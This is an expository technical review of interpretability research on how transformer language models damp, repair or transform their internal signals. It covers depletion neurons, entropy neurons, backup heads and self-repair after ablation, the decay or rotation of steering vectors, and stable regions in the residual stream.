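| Conditional enrichment | Same direction | Unrelated | Adds to what it detects if a separate condition holds | Early-middle layers |
| Depletion | Opposite direction | Related | Subtracts from what it detects | Last few layers |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite direction | Unrelated | Subtracts if a separate condition holds | Later-middle layers of some models |
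| Proportional change | Unrelated | Related | Adds to or subtracts from the gate's content, depending on the input reading | Early-middle and last few layers |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes something that it doesn't detect | About three quarters of all neurons in Llama 3.2 3B |

In Llama 3.2 3B, more than 80 per cent of the neurons outside the last class are conditional enrichment neurons. In every model, the typical cosine between a neuron's input and output vectors is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. Judging by the weights alone, these networks mostly strengthen content early on and start to oppose it only near the output.

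The formula also shows how the subtraction should scale. Suppose an added vector points along a neuron's input vector and is perpendicular to its gate vector. The gate value stays the same, so the neuron's feedback gain along the added vector is

g = SiLU(⟨w_gate, y⟩) · ‖w_in‖ · ‖w_out‖ · cos(w_in, w_out)

if we ignore the change in normalization. With a gate value of 2, lengths of 0.5 and a cosine of −0.6, the gain is −0.3. The neuron removes a fixed share of whatever lies along its input vector, so it shows a dose-response but treats normal and excessive amounts alike.

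The gate of an unconditional depletion neuron reads the same content that the neuron subtracts, so the neuron can remove a larger share of larger amounts. Suppose it reads an amount a through both vectors and subtracts 0.05 · SiLU(a) · a. It then removes about 4 per cent of an amount of 1, 9 per cent of an amount of 2 and 20 per cent of an amount of 4. This is much closer to controlling an excess than what the erasing heads in GELU-4L do. Normalization would limit the effect for very large amounts, and real neurons rarely come close to this ideal, since their input and output vectors almost never point in exactly opposite directions.

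The examples Gerstner and Schütze examined on real text are less clear-cut. One depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B often weakens the word "again" after punctuation, when the next word turns out to be "meanwhile" or "instead". But after a word such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation and already weakly present in the stream, the neuron's gate value is slightly negative, which flips the sign of its output and strengthens "again".

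A conditional depletion neuron in the same model promotes "these", as in "these days", when "these" is missing from the prediction but words like "today" and "nowadays" are present. Its weights deplete the "minus these" direction, but in practice it adds a word that earlier layers had left out. Opposing weights therefore don't establish that a neuron restrains an overactive component. Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablations, and they chose neurons from the last few layers that they expected to be easy to interpret.

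### Why the weights and the activity seem to disagree

The order of enrichment and depletion is roughly the reverse of what researchers see when they measure what layers do as the model runs. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* and Patrawala and colleagues both place most of the opposition in the first half to two thirds of the network, but the early-middle layers contain many neurons whose weights should strengthen what they read.

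The gates may explain this, because a slightly closed gate has a negative value, which reverses the sign of the gain. A conditional enrichment neuron with a gate value of −0.27 subtracts from the content it would strengthen if its gate were open. *Closed Gates Leak* traces the damping between neighbouring layers to neurons in this state. If most gates in the early-middle layers are slightly closed at any given token, many enrichment neurons would damp disturbances there, and depletion neurons near the output would amplify them.

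This is a guess, because one neuron with a wide-open gate can outweigh many that leak. An easy check would be to multiply each neuron's weights by its actual gate value on real text and add up the gains in each layer. Attention heads also contribute to the layer measurements, but Gerstner and Schütze's classes don't cover them.

The pattern differs again in older models. Gerstner and Schütze cite work by Gurnee and colleagues on GPT-2, whose neurons have no separate gate. In that model, depletion neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers. Voita and colleagues found early neurons in OPT, another ungated model, that detect particular tokens and then suppress them. Findings about subtraction in ungated models may not apply to the gated models that replaced them.

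### Lowering confidence without subtracting anything

Some neurons in the last layer reduce the model's confidence without removing anything from the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so a confident prediction has low entropy. Entropy neurons have unusually large output vectors, but those vectors point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

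A vector in one of these directions adds almost nothing to any logit directly, but it makes the stream longer, so the final normalization divides the whole stream by a larger number. For example, suppose the stream has length 10 and three candidate tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron adds 7.5 units in one of these directions, which raises the length to 12.5. The logits shrink to 3.2, 1.6 and 0, which keeps the tokens in the same order but lowers the top token's probability from 87 to 80 per cent.

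Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this route by fixing each neuron's activation at its average, first with the normalization factor free to change and then with it frozen. Freezing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small but a large difference for six entropy neurons, so much of the entropy neurons' influence passes through the rescaling. Rescaling accounts for about 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

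The strongest of the six neurons acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing a large loss when it is confidently wrong. To find out what activates it, Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. During the repetition, GPT-2 Small can copy the next token from the first pass, so its confidence rises sharply, and the neuron's activation changes too. When they stopped the activation from rising above its first-pass average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent.

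The neuron depends on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. Stolfo and colleagues disabled these heads by forcing them to attend to the first token of the text. Disabling one head lowered the neuron's activation considerably, and disabling three together brought the activation close to its level on text that doesn't repeat.

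The neuron responds to earlier copying, and responds more when more copying heads are active. This is some evidence of a dose-response, but Stolfo and colleagues interpret the signal as an indication that the text is repeating, which is different from measuring how overconfident the model is. They didn't strengthen one induction head in steps and record how the neuron's response changed.

Calling this damping of an overactive component would also be a stretch. If a head has pushed a wrong word above the right one, an entropy neuron brings their logits closer together but can't reverse their order, which copy suppression can sometimes do. The head's excess output stays in the residual stream at full size, while the model's confidence falls across all candidates at once.

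Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions closer to, or further from, the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. One of these, in Pythia 410M, moves the predictions closer by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model, on average, favours common tokens more than their frequency justifies. The neuron therefore opposes a real excess along a known direction. But the excess is an average over many texts, so a neuron could offset much of it without measuring its size at the current token.

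GPT-2 and Phi-2 have strong entropy neurons, even though Patrawala and colleagues found no adjacent-layer correction in GPT-2 or Phi models. A network can evidently learn to limit its output confidence without layers that regularly reverse one another's contributions.

### Confidence that rises and then falls

Damping also occurs before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked confidence across the layers of Phi-2, Mistral 7B and models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Most of their tests used MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

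They scored each layer by its expected calibration error. To compute this, they grouped predictions by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. If a layer gives 90 per cent confidence to 100 answers and 70 of them are correct, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

On the humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy stays near the chance level of 25 per cent until about layer 22 and levels off at about layer 26. Its calibration error rises from layer 25 to layer 28, then falls until layer 31. By then its answers are largely fixed, so the last few layers mostly change its confidence in them. Joshi and colleagues call this a confidence correction phase, in which the model becomes temporarily overconfident and later layers adjust its confidence.

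Late layers that damped an excess would produce an overshoot followed by a correction. The same curve would appear if the last layers lowered confidence by a fixed amount on every question, or if they responded to cues in the question rather than to the confidence that earlier layers had built up. The logit lens may also exaggerate the overshoot, because the unembedding matrix is suited to the final stream and can misread the stream three layers earlier. To show that the correction grows with the excess, an experimenter would have to raise the model's confidence artificially at layer 26 and measure whether the last layers then remove more of it.

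Joshi and colleagues did intervene in the stream, but for a different purpose. They found a direction along which a small push improves calibration without lowering accuracy. This direction affects confidence largely separately from the choice of answer, so later layers could in principle adjust confidence without changing the answer. The result also shows that the model's own correction is incomplete, since an outside push can still improve calibration.

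The correction may matter less in chatbots than in the base models they are built from. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2026) finds that base models are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers to questions, and that instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, systematically breaks this calibration. Reasoning step by step before answering also breaks it. If late layers restrain confidence in tuned models, they don't do so enough to restore the calibration the models had before tuning.

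## What happens when a component is removed

When an experimenter removes a component that an eraser was opposing, the eraser subtracts less, so the output falls by less than the component was contributing. Deletion experiments can therefore provide evidence of damping, even though they usually leave too little of a signal rather than too much.

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the correct word. The table compares three components that might come later in the network.

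| Later component | Adds normally | Adds once the head is gone | Logit before | Logit after | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always subtracts 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Erases 70% of what it finds | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Backup that replaces 70% of what is missing | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Removing the head causes the same drop of 0.6 and the same self-repair whether the later component is an eraser or a backup. In both cases the head's output falls by 2 and the later component's rises by 1.4, a feedback gain of −0.7 in logits. But the eraser was already subtracting from the head's effect, and the "repair" happens only because it stops. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, and it can restore at most the amount the eraser was subtracting.

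### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, discovered backup heads while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. They traced the answer to 26 attention heads, including three name movers and the copy suppressors L10H7 and L11H10. The backup heads don't normally copy the correct name, but do when researchers knock out the name movers.

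In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much these backups restore. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Removing all three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups already contributed before any removal, and they contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal output, the margin fell by roughly another 0.6, so the extra output supports the answer.

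The backups also respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. Gong and colleagues look for backups by checking which heads matter more after a chosen set is removed. When they repeated the search with 16 other trios of heads, whose removal disturbed the output about as much and at similar depths, they found the backups no better than chance.

Copy suppression also contributes to the repair. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after ablating the name movers, and found that the two copy suppressors account for 39 per cent of the total change. The ablation weakens the prediction of the name, so these two heads suppress it less.

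The backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and copy it more when the name movers are removed. It isn't clear what signal they respond to. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit made little difference to most backup heads, so something else in that output must suppress them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar repair in Chinchilla 7B, a much larger model, and named it the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In the examples they describe, ablating one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more to the top-scoring word, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers also lowered that word's logit less than before.

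When attention layers in the middle of the network were ablated, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues found that later attention layers did more of the repair when the ablated layer was early, and MLPs did more when it was deep. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the repair came from MLPs erasing less. The repair also matched the loss most closely at that layer, where the size of the loss explained 92 per cent of the variance in repair across prompts. This is good evidence of a dose-response, since later layers that subtracted a fixed amount would restore nothing.

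The 70 per cent reaction is not directly comparable with the modest reversals between neighbouring layers. It combines the reactions of all later layers, and measures them only along the direction for the word that the model already favours.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. Dropout had seemed a natural explanation for backup heads because it trains a model to work with parts missing.

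### A million tokens of ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about two names are narrow tests. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile, the model's training text, and ran similar tests on other models. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token.

For some heads, the size of the direct effect hardly predicts how far the logit falls when the head is removed. On some tokens the repair exceeds the loss, so removing a helpful head raises the correct token's logit. A component that only erases 70 per cent of a head's output can't produce this. Some of the variation may come from the method, because Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, which adds content of its own. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that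 heads which track the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to be repaired.

To find which neurons compensate for a missing head, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and identified the neuron that compensated most on each token. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. In Llama 7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect on more than 40 per cent of the selected tokens. The neurons involved vary with the text, and in the Pythia-160M test no single neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

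These results support anti-erasure in a few neurons at a time, but they probably exaggerate it, because choosing the neuron whose contribution rises most favours neurons that start out low. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the layer change slightly, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel out. Normalization accounts for part of the remaining repair.

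### The same repair from different sources

How much of the repair comes from reduced erasure depends heavily on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of repair in six Pythia models, using the sentences about two names. They silenced the strongest name-copying heads until this directly reduced the margin by about 0.8 logits. The final drop in the margin is that direct loss minus what the rest of the model restores. The table gives the results for four of the models, in logits.

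| Pythia model | Direct loss | Restored by weaker copy suppression | Restored by other heads | Restored by MLPs | Restored by normalization | Drop in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

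In the two smallest models, the margin ends up higher than before the damage, but they recover in different ways, which the margin alone doesn't show. The 410M model recovers mainly because its copy suppressors subtract less, which points to damping in the intact model. The 1B model recovers because other heads add more, with one head supplying most of the increase, so its recovery doesn't point to damping.

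The largest model restores less than a third of the loss. Its copy suppressors normally subtract only about 5 per cent of the margin, compared with about 25 per cent in the 410M model, so they can restore less by subtracting less. Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppressing heads in each model and may have missed others in the larger ones. Any missed heads would appear in the column for other heads, but that figure is also small.

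When a component is removed, some heads may reduce the damage while others add to it, so a small net change can be the sum of larger changes that partly cancel out. Holding 34 backup heads of the 12B model at their normal output increased the drop in the margin by about 0.30, even though the other heads' net contribution had risen by only 0.07.

Gupta and colleagues also tested what triggers the two kinds of repair. They removed the copying heads' output from the input to selected later heads but left it in the residual stream for the rest of the model. The copy suppressors subtracted less, as they do after a full ablation, but the backup heads hardly reacted, or reacted slightly in the wrong direction. The suppressors therefore respond to the copied signal itself, as damping requires, whereas the backups seem to depend on wider changes in the computation.

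### Weakening a signal by degrees

Comparing a model with and without a component gives only two measurements, so it can't show how the response changes between them. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal in steps. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each of four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the answer.

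The researchers shifted these neurons in steps from their normal activation towards their activation on the partner statement. At each step, they measured how much 81 later neurons and other small units contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly. Of those, 52 contributed more as the signal weakened and 16 contributed less. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at two strengths in between, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model.

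A component that stayed inactive until a failure and then switched on would produce a bend instead of a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent self-repair is a constant gain that also operates in the intact model, and that ablation only exposes it. This is convincing for these units but less certain for self-repair in general, because they studied one task at one answer position. They also chose the units because they write words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical.

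Their work also suggests why self-repair looks so noisy elsewhere. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. An activation of 4, halfway between, carries no information about which statement the model was given. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which is twice as far below that midpoint as the false statement's normal activation. The result is a signal for "false" that is twice as strong as the false statement normally produces, whichever statement the model was given. This reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one, by amounts that vary from pair to pair.

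### Information that reappears

Removing content from the stream may have little effect if later layers can recover it from somewhere else. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, by Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), gives an example from AION-1, a transformer that processes images and brightness measurements of galaxies. They trained linear probes to estimate how spread out a galaxy's light is. After the first of the model's 12 blocks, a probe explained about 90 per cent of the variation between galaxies (R² = 0.903).

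They then erased the direction that carried this information from the first block's output, which reduced the R² to 0. Immediately after the next block's attention sublayer, the R² was back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 without the erasure.

The apparent return to a set point is uncertain because R² measures how well a probe can recover the information, not how much of a direction the stream contains. The probes also read an average over all of a galaxy's tokens, so individual tokens may have kept information that the erasure didn't remove. The second block might then compute the same quantity whether or not anything is missing. Testing whether it reacted would require comparing its attention sublayer's output with and without the erasure.

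The information that reappeared evidently did not fully replace what Zhang and colleagues had removed. The model's main task in the study was to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance. After the erasure, the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the network fell from 0.918 to 0.865, while a control erasure lowered it by only 0.011.

Some of the redundancy exists before any later layer can react. The best single head in the first block gave an R² of 0.767 for the spread of a galaxy's light, and the other 11 heads together gave 0.771 without it. Silencing that head changed the accuracy of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002. The other heads already carried the information, so they didn't need to compensate.

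### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Transformers can also tolerate the loss of entire layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reported that deleting any layer except the first barely increased perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped the order of neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Tested on text from the Pile, the models generally kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy.

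The first layer was again an exception, and disturbing it ruined the predictions. Lad and colleagues suggest that it extends the embedding, and that without it the later layers receive input unlike any in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

Self-repair could contribute to this robustness, but the additive design may explain much of it. Deleting a middle layer removes one term from a long sum and leaves the others in place. If the later layers depend mostly on the remaining terms, their outputs will barely change, and the model will perform almost as well even if nothing compensates. Lad and colleagues measured the final predictions, which can't show whether the network compensated for the deletion or was barely affected by it.

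The GPT-2 swaps have no bearing on adjacent-layer correction, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in that model. Repeating the swaps in Llama 3 or Mistral, where the correction is strong, would be a much better test. A layer can't reverse a contribution that its neighbour hasn't added yet, so swapping should do serious damage if that reversal is essential.

### How ablation misjudges importance

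Researchers often rank components by how much deleting each one worsens the output. Backups make this ranking unreliable. By this measure, the three name movers in GPT-2 Small look unimportant, although they are the main heads that write the answer. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each group separately.

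Erasers cause a different problem. In the example at the start of this section, the head adds 2 logits and the eraser removes 1.4, so the head's net effect on the prediction is 0.6. Ablation gives this net effect, which understates what the head writes but correctly measures how much the result depends on the head. The direct effect of 2 would overstate that dependence. In Chinchilla 7B, McGrath and colleagues found that direct effects exceeded ablation effects for most prompts and layers, which could reflect backups, erasers or both.

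The errors matter less if the aim is only to separate important components from unimportant ones. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one should still stand out if the model only partly repairs its loss. Complete repair is a bigger problem because it could make an essential component look irrelevant.

Deleting components in combination can reveal effects that single deletions miss. Gong and colleagues' method measures how much more each head matters after the main heads are removed. In GPT-2 Small, it ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method they tried that used only the intact model. In a wider set of tests, its scores agreed only weakly with measured repair, with an average rank correlation of 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to know which heads to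 remove first.

Repair can also mislead engineers about how much damage compression does. Gupta and colleagues stored each weight in the name-copying heads with only 4 bits, a common way of making models cheaper to run, which weakens the heads without deleting them. The share of the direct loss that reached the output was 55 per cent in the 410M Pythia model and 91 per cent in the 12B model. A compression method that looks harmless in a small model may therefore do more damage in a large one.

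### Why a shortage is a poor test of a surplus

A component that compensates when an earlier component's contribution shrinks may do nothing when that contribution is too large. Suppose an experimenter can set the contribution of the head from the earlier example, which normally adds 2 logits, to any value. The table shows what three later components would then add.

| Head's contribution | Eraser that removes 70% | Backup that cannot go below zero | Component that corrects 70% of any departure from 2 |
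|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 (normal) | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.8 | 0 | −1.4 |

The backup and the component with a target behave differently only when the head's contribution rises above normal, so they cannot be distinguished by removing the head, even gradually.

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small probably have a similar floor. They help by copying a name, and a head that attends to the name less and less will eventually just stop copying it. Together they normally contribute 0.57 to the margin. If that contribution can't go below zero, they could offset at most 0.57 of a surplus from the name movers, even though they add 1.11 when the name movers are removed.

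Ablating a component creates a surplus when that component was subtracting something. McDougall and colleagues report that when they remove the copy suppressor L10H7, the other copy suppressor, L11H10, often takes over. The word that L10H7 would have suppressed is still strongly predicted at the next layer, and L11H10 responds to that prediction. L11H10 is reacting to an excess, but only to the modest amount that L10H7 would normally have removed.

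## What happens when a direction is made too strong

Steering produces a surplus directly. If later layers damp it, the amount left along the added vector should shrink with depth.

Hahami and colleagues injected vectors for concepts such as "origami" and "betrayal" into the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The stream's component along the injected vector shrank roughly exponentially over the following layers, and the stream turned back towards the direction it would have had without the injection. They conclude that the network actively weakens disturbances.

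An exponential fall means that each layer removes about the same share of what reaches it. Many layers with a small negative feedback gain would produce this, but so would layers that only rotate the disturbance. If each layer rotated it by 30 degrees into a new direction, the component along the original vector would shrink by 13 per cent per layer. After ten layers, 24 per cent of that component would be left, although the disturbance would still have its full length.

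The same paper contains evidence that the disturbance survives in another form. In one test, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence it was. They used the logit lens to read the model's answer at each layer. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, and the model's answer was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. The injection's influence on the answer grew while the projection onto the injected vector was falling. Attention heads had carried information about the injection to the final token, and that projection can miss anything that has moved to another direction or token.

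The model could locate the injection only when it happened in an early layer. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the network damps late disturbances before they can affect the answer. This explanation is strange, because a late injection has fewer layers left to weaken it. The injection's size relative to the activations may matter more. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a smaller disturbance in a later layer. A late injection also leaves the model few layers to turn the information into an answer, as Hahami and colleagues also propose.

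### Telling decay from rotation and dilution

Suppose an experimenter adds 10 units to a stream of length 50, along a vector v at right angles to the stream, and the stream later grows to length 200.

| Case | Amount along v | Length of the whole difference | Cosine between the two streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the injection | 10 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Later, after decay | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Later, after rotation | 2 | 10 | 1.00 |
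| Later, after dilution alone | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |

The cosine rises to 1.00 in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them. The amount along v separates dilution from the other two, and the length of the whole difference separates decay from rotation. Both decay and rotation count as damping along v, but only decay removes the disturbance. After a rotation, the 10 units may still affect the output, perhaps more than they would have along v.

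The total difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams can also grow. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* reports an experiment on Pythia that changed either the stream's angle or its length, with each disturbance having size 5.0. By the final layer, the difference had grown to 123.8 for the angle change and 38.9 for the length change, partly because the stream itself grows. Still, if the larger difference had a cosine of only 0.1 with the original disturbance, its component in that direction would be about 12, more than the initial 5.0. A network can therefore turn a disturbance almost completely away from its original direction without reducing the amount along that direction.

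The clearest evidence for rotation comes from Gemma 2 9B. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained the model to report when someone had injected a concept vector and to name the concept. They injected the vectors at layer 28 of 42 and tried to predict the resulting change in the residual stream at the last layer. A scaled copy of the injected vector had a cosine of 0.44 with the actual change. Multiplying the injected vector by a fixed matrix and adding a constant vector, both fitted on 140 concepts, gave a cosine of 0.85 on 28 others.

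Scaling a vector doesn't change its direction, so 0.44 is the typical cosine between the injected vector and the final change it produced. Only about a fifth of that change's squared length lay along the injected vector. The amount along the injected vector may not have fallen at all, because it would stay constant if the change's total length grew 2.3 times.

The training doesn't seem to have created this transformation. A matrix of the same kind predicted the final change almost as well with the fine-tuned weights switched off (0.79) as with them on (0.83). Detection also depends on the transformed version of the vector. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected the predicted change directly at the last layer, the model's probability of reporting an injection was 0.503, nearly the same as the 0.502 in a full steered run. Injecting the original vector at that layer gave only 0.326, and random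 noise of the same length gave 0.309.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, each of which made Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Llama 3.1 8B better at maths. Within a few layers, the change caused by an early layer's vector was nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for each later layer, so the early vector had not turned into the later ones as its effect passed up the network.

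This result shows that a vector can keep its effect on the answers even as the direction of the change it causes shifts. It doesn't measure decay, because Sinii and colleagues compared that change with the later layers' vectors rather than with the one they had injected. In the Qwen model, the change at any one token always had a cosine above 0.3 with the average change at that layer, so the disturbance drifted fairly consistently instead of becoming noise. Vectors injected at any layer except the last also caused similar changes at the output, with cosines of at least 0.75.

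Trained vectors are probably unusual, though, because training keeps whatever improves the final answer and so would tend to avoid directions that later layers cancel. A concept vector that an experimenter computes from a few dozen texts hasn't been selected this way.

An experimenter could test which part of a disturbance still affects the output by letting it run to a late layer, splitting the difference from the normal activations into the part along v and the rest, and removing each part separately. If removing the part along v restores the normal output, the surviving excess caused the change. If removing the rest restores it, the network had converted the vector into something else. Repeating the test with a random vector of equal length would show whether either result is specific to the concept.

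*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers a baseline for such comparisons. It measures a layer's general sensitivity to disturbances by adding ten random vectors, each 1 per cent as long as the stream, and dividing the resulting change in the logits by the length of the added vector. A concept vector whose effect is well below that baseline would be a good candidate for damping, though this measure can't show whether the vector decays or rotates.

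### Content that the model can work out again

A disturbance can disappear because later layers recompute the content from information the experimenter did not change. This probably happens in LLaDA and Dream, the diffusion language models in *Subliminal Clocks*. Their drafts start entirely as mask tokens, and at every layer, probes can read an estimate of how much of the draft is finished.

The researchers shifted this estimate at layer 6 of LLaDA, as if the draft were at a different stage. The probes' readings moved back over the following layers and nearly matched those of an undisturbed run by the final blocks. Steering early layers this way changed the predicted probabilities about as much as random vectors of the same length did. Steering at layer 29 changed them about twice as much as random vectors did.

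This is the closest thing to a set point in the steering experiments, and the text supplies the target. The masks are still in the draft, so later layers can estimate its progress afresh even after the experimenter has changed the earlier estimate. But the probes can't show whether those layers also subtract the false estimate. Each layer's probe is trained to find that layer's current estimate, so the old one could remain in a direction that the probe doesn't measure.

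When the researchers steered towards a completely finished draft, a discrepancy remained even in the deepest layers. A constant rate of correction could produce this result, so it does not show that correction fails above some limit. If the network removed 90 per cent of every error, an error of 10 percentage points would shrink to 1 and barely show on a graph, while one of 80 would shrink to a visible 8. The result would point to a limit only if the network removed a smaller share of larger errors.

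*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* describes a similar recovery in ordinary language models. It examines a narrow subspace of the residual stream, usually a handful of directions along which prompts differ most. An intervention about an eighth of the way through the network rotated the part of the stream in this subspace by roughly 102 degrees. By the second-to-last layer, the angle had fallen to between 0.2 and 1.7 degrees in seven dense models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, recovered less completely. One was still about 30 degrees off on a more varied set of prompts.

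Dilution can produce much of this recovery. Suppose the subspace holds 1 unit at the point of the rotation and later layers add 39 more in the normal direction. The rotated unit remains, but the total ends up about 1.5 degrees off. Dilution alone would explain the result only if growth were that large, since eightfold growth would leave the total about 8 degrees off. We can't tell from the angles alone how much of the recovery is active correction.

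The network recovers far less well from changes outside that subspace. Shuffling the thousands of remaining dimensions, while keeping their total length, moved the predictions about 55 times as far as rotating the narrow subspace did, but it also disturbed far more of the stream. A fairer comparison is between shuffling those dimensions and halving their values, which leaves their direction unchanged. Halving did only a sixtieth as much damage. Normalization removes part of a change in length, so this tolerance doesn't require the network to correct for the change either.

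Fernando and Guitchounts tested recovery from a wider range of changes than adding one concept. They plotted the path of Llama 3.1 8B's stream in a low-dimensional projection, displaced the stream to various points, and tracked it over the next six layers. After a displacement at layer 0 or layer 7, the stream moved back towards its earlier states. After later displacements, it moved in an orderly way, but not towards its original position.

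The layers must have responded to the displacement to produce the early pull. If they had added the same thing to every stream, the streams would have stayed the same distance apart. However, the projection leaves out most of the 4,096 dimensions, so a displaced stream could appear to return while the difference moved into dimensions the plot doesn't show. Fernando and Guitchounts call the result preliminary.

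### Stable regions

Small and large disturbances may have quite different effects. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, showed this by moving gradually from one real state of the stream to another. They took two prompts that differed in their last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". After the first layer, they replaced the stream at the last token with

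A + α(B − A)

where A and B are its values for the two prompts and α goes from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the stream after the last layer had moved from its value at α = 0.

For prompts with different continuations, the distance stayed almost flat at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and flattened out again near B. If the network passed everything on in proportion, the distance would have risen in a straight line. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance rose in a nearly straight line, which they take to mean that both states lie in the same region.

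Training produces these regions. The curves were nearly straight in untrained OLMo models and became sharper during training. They were also sharper in larger models, in tests with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not in Gemma. This counts against a simple link between these regions and adjacent-layer correction, which Gemma has and GPT-2 lacks.

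Inside a stable region, the network behaves as if it corrects small errors, but at a boundary a small extra push produces a large change. This is more like having several targets than one. The output stays near the target for A until the disturbance is large enough, then moves to the target for B.

A disturbance can grow even where the curve is flat, because the curve shows each distance as a share of the full distance between the two final states. Suppose A and B are 10 units apart after the first layer and 500 units apart at the end. Moving a tenth of the way after the first layer is a disturbance of 1 unit. If the output then moves by 2 per cent of the full distance, it moves 10 units, so the disturbance has grown tenfold.

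A step can also arise without any error correction. The word after "very" is often an adjective and the word after "in" usually isn't, so a good model has to switch from one kind of prediction to the other somewhere between the two. A component that selects the kind of prediction would produce a flat-jump-flat curve even if it served no other purpose. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a 2025 follow-up, accordingly treats the plateaus as learned non-linearities and investigates where in the network they arise.

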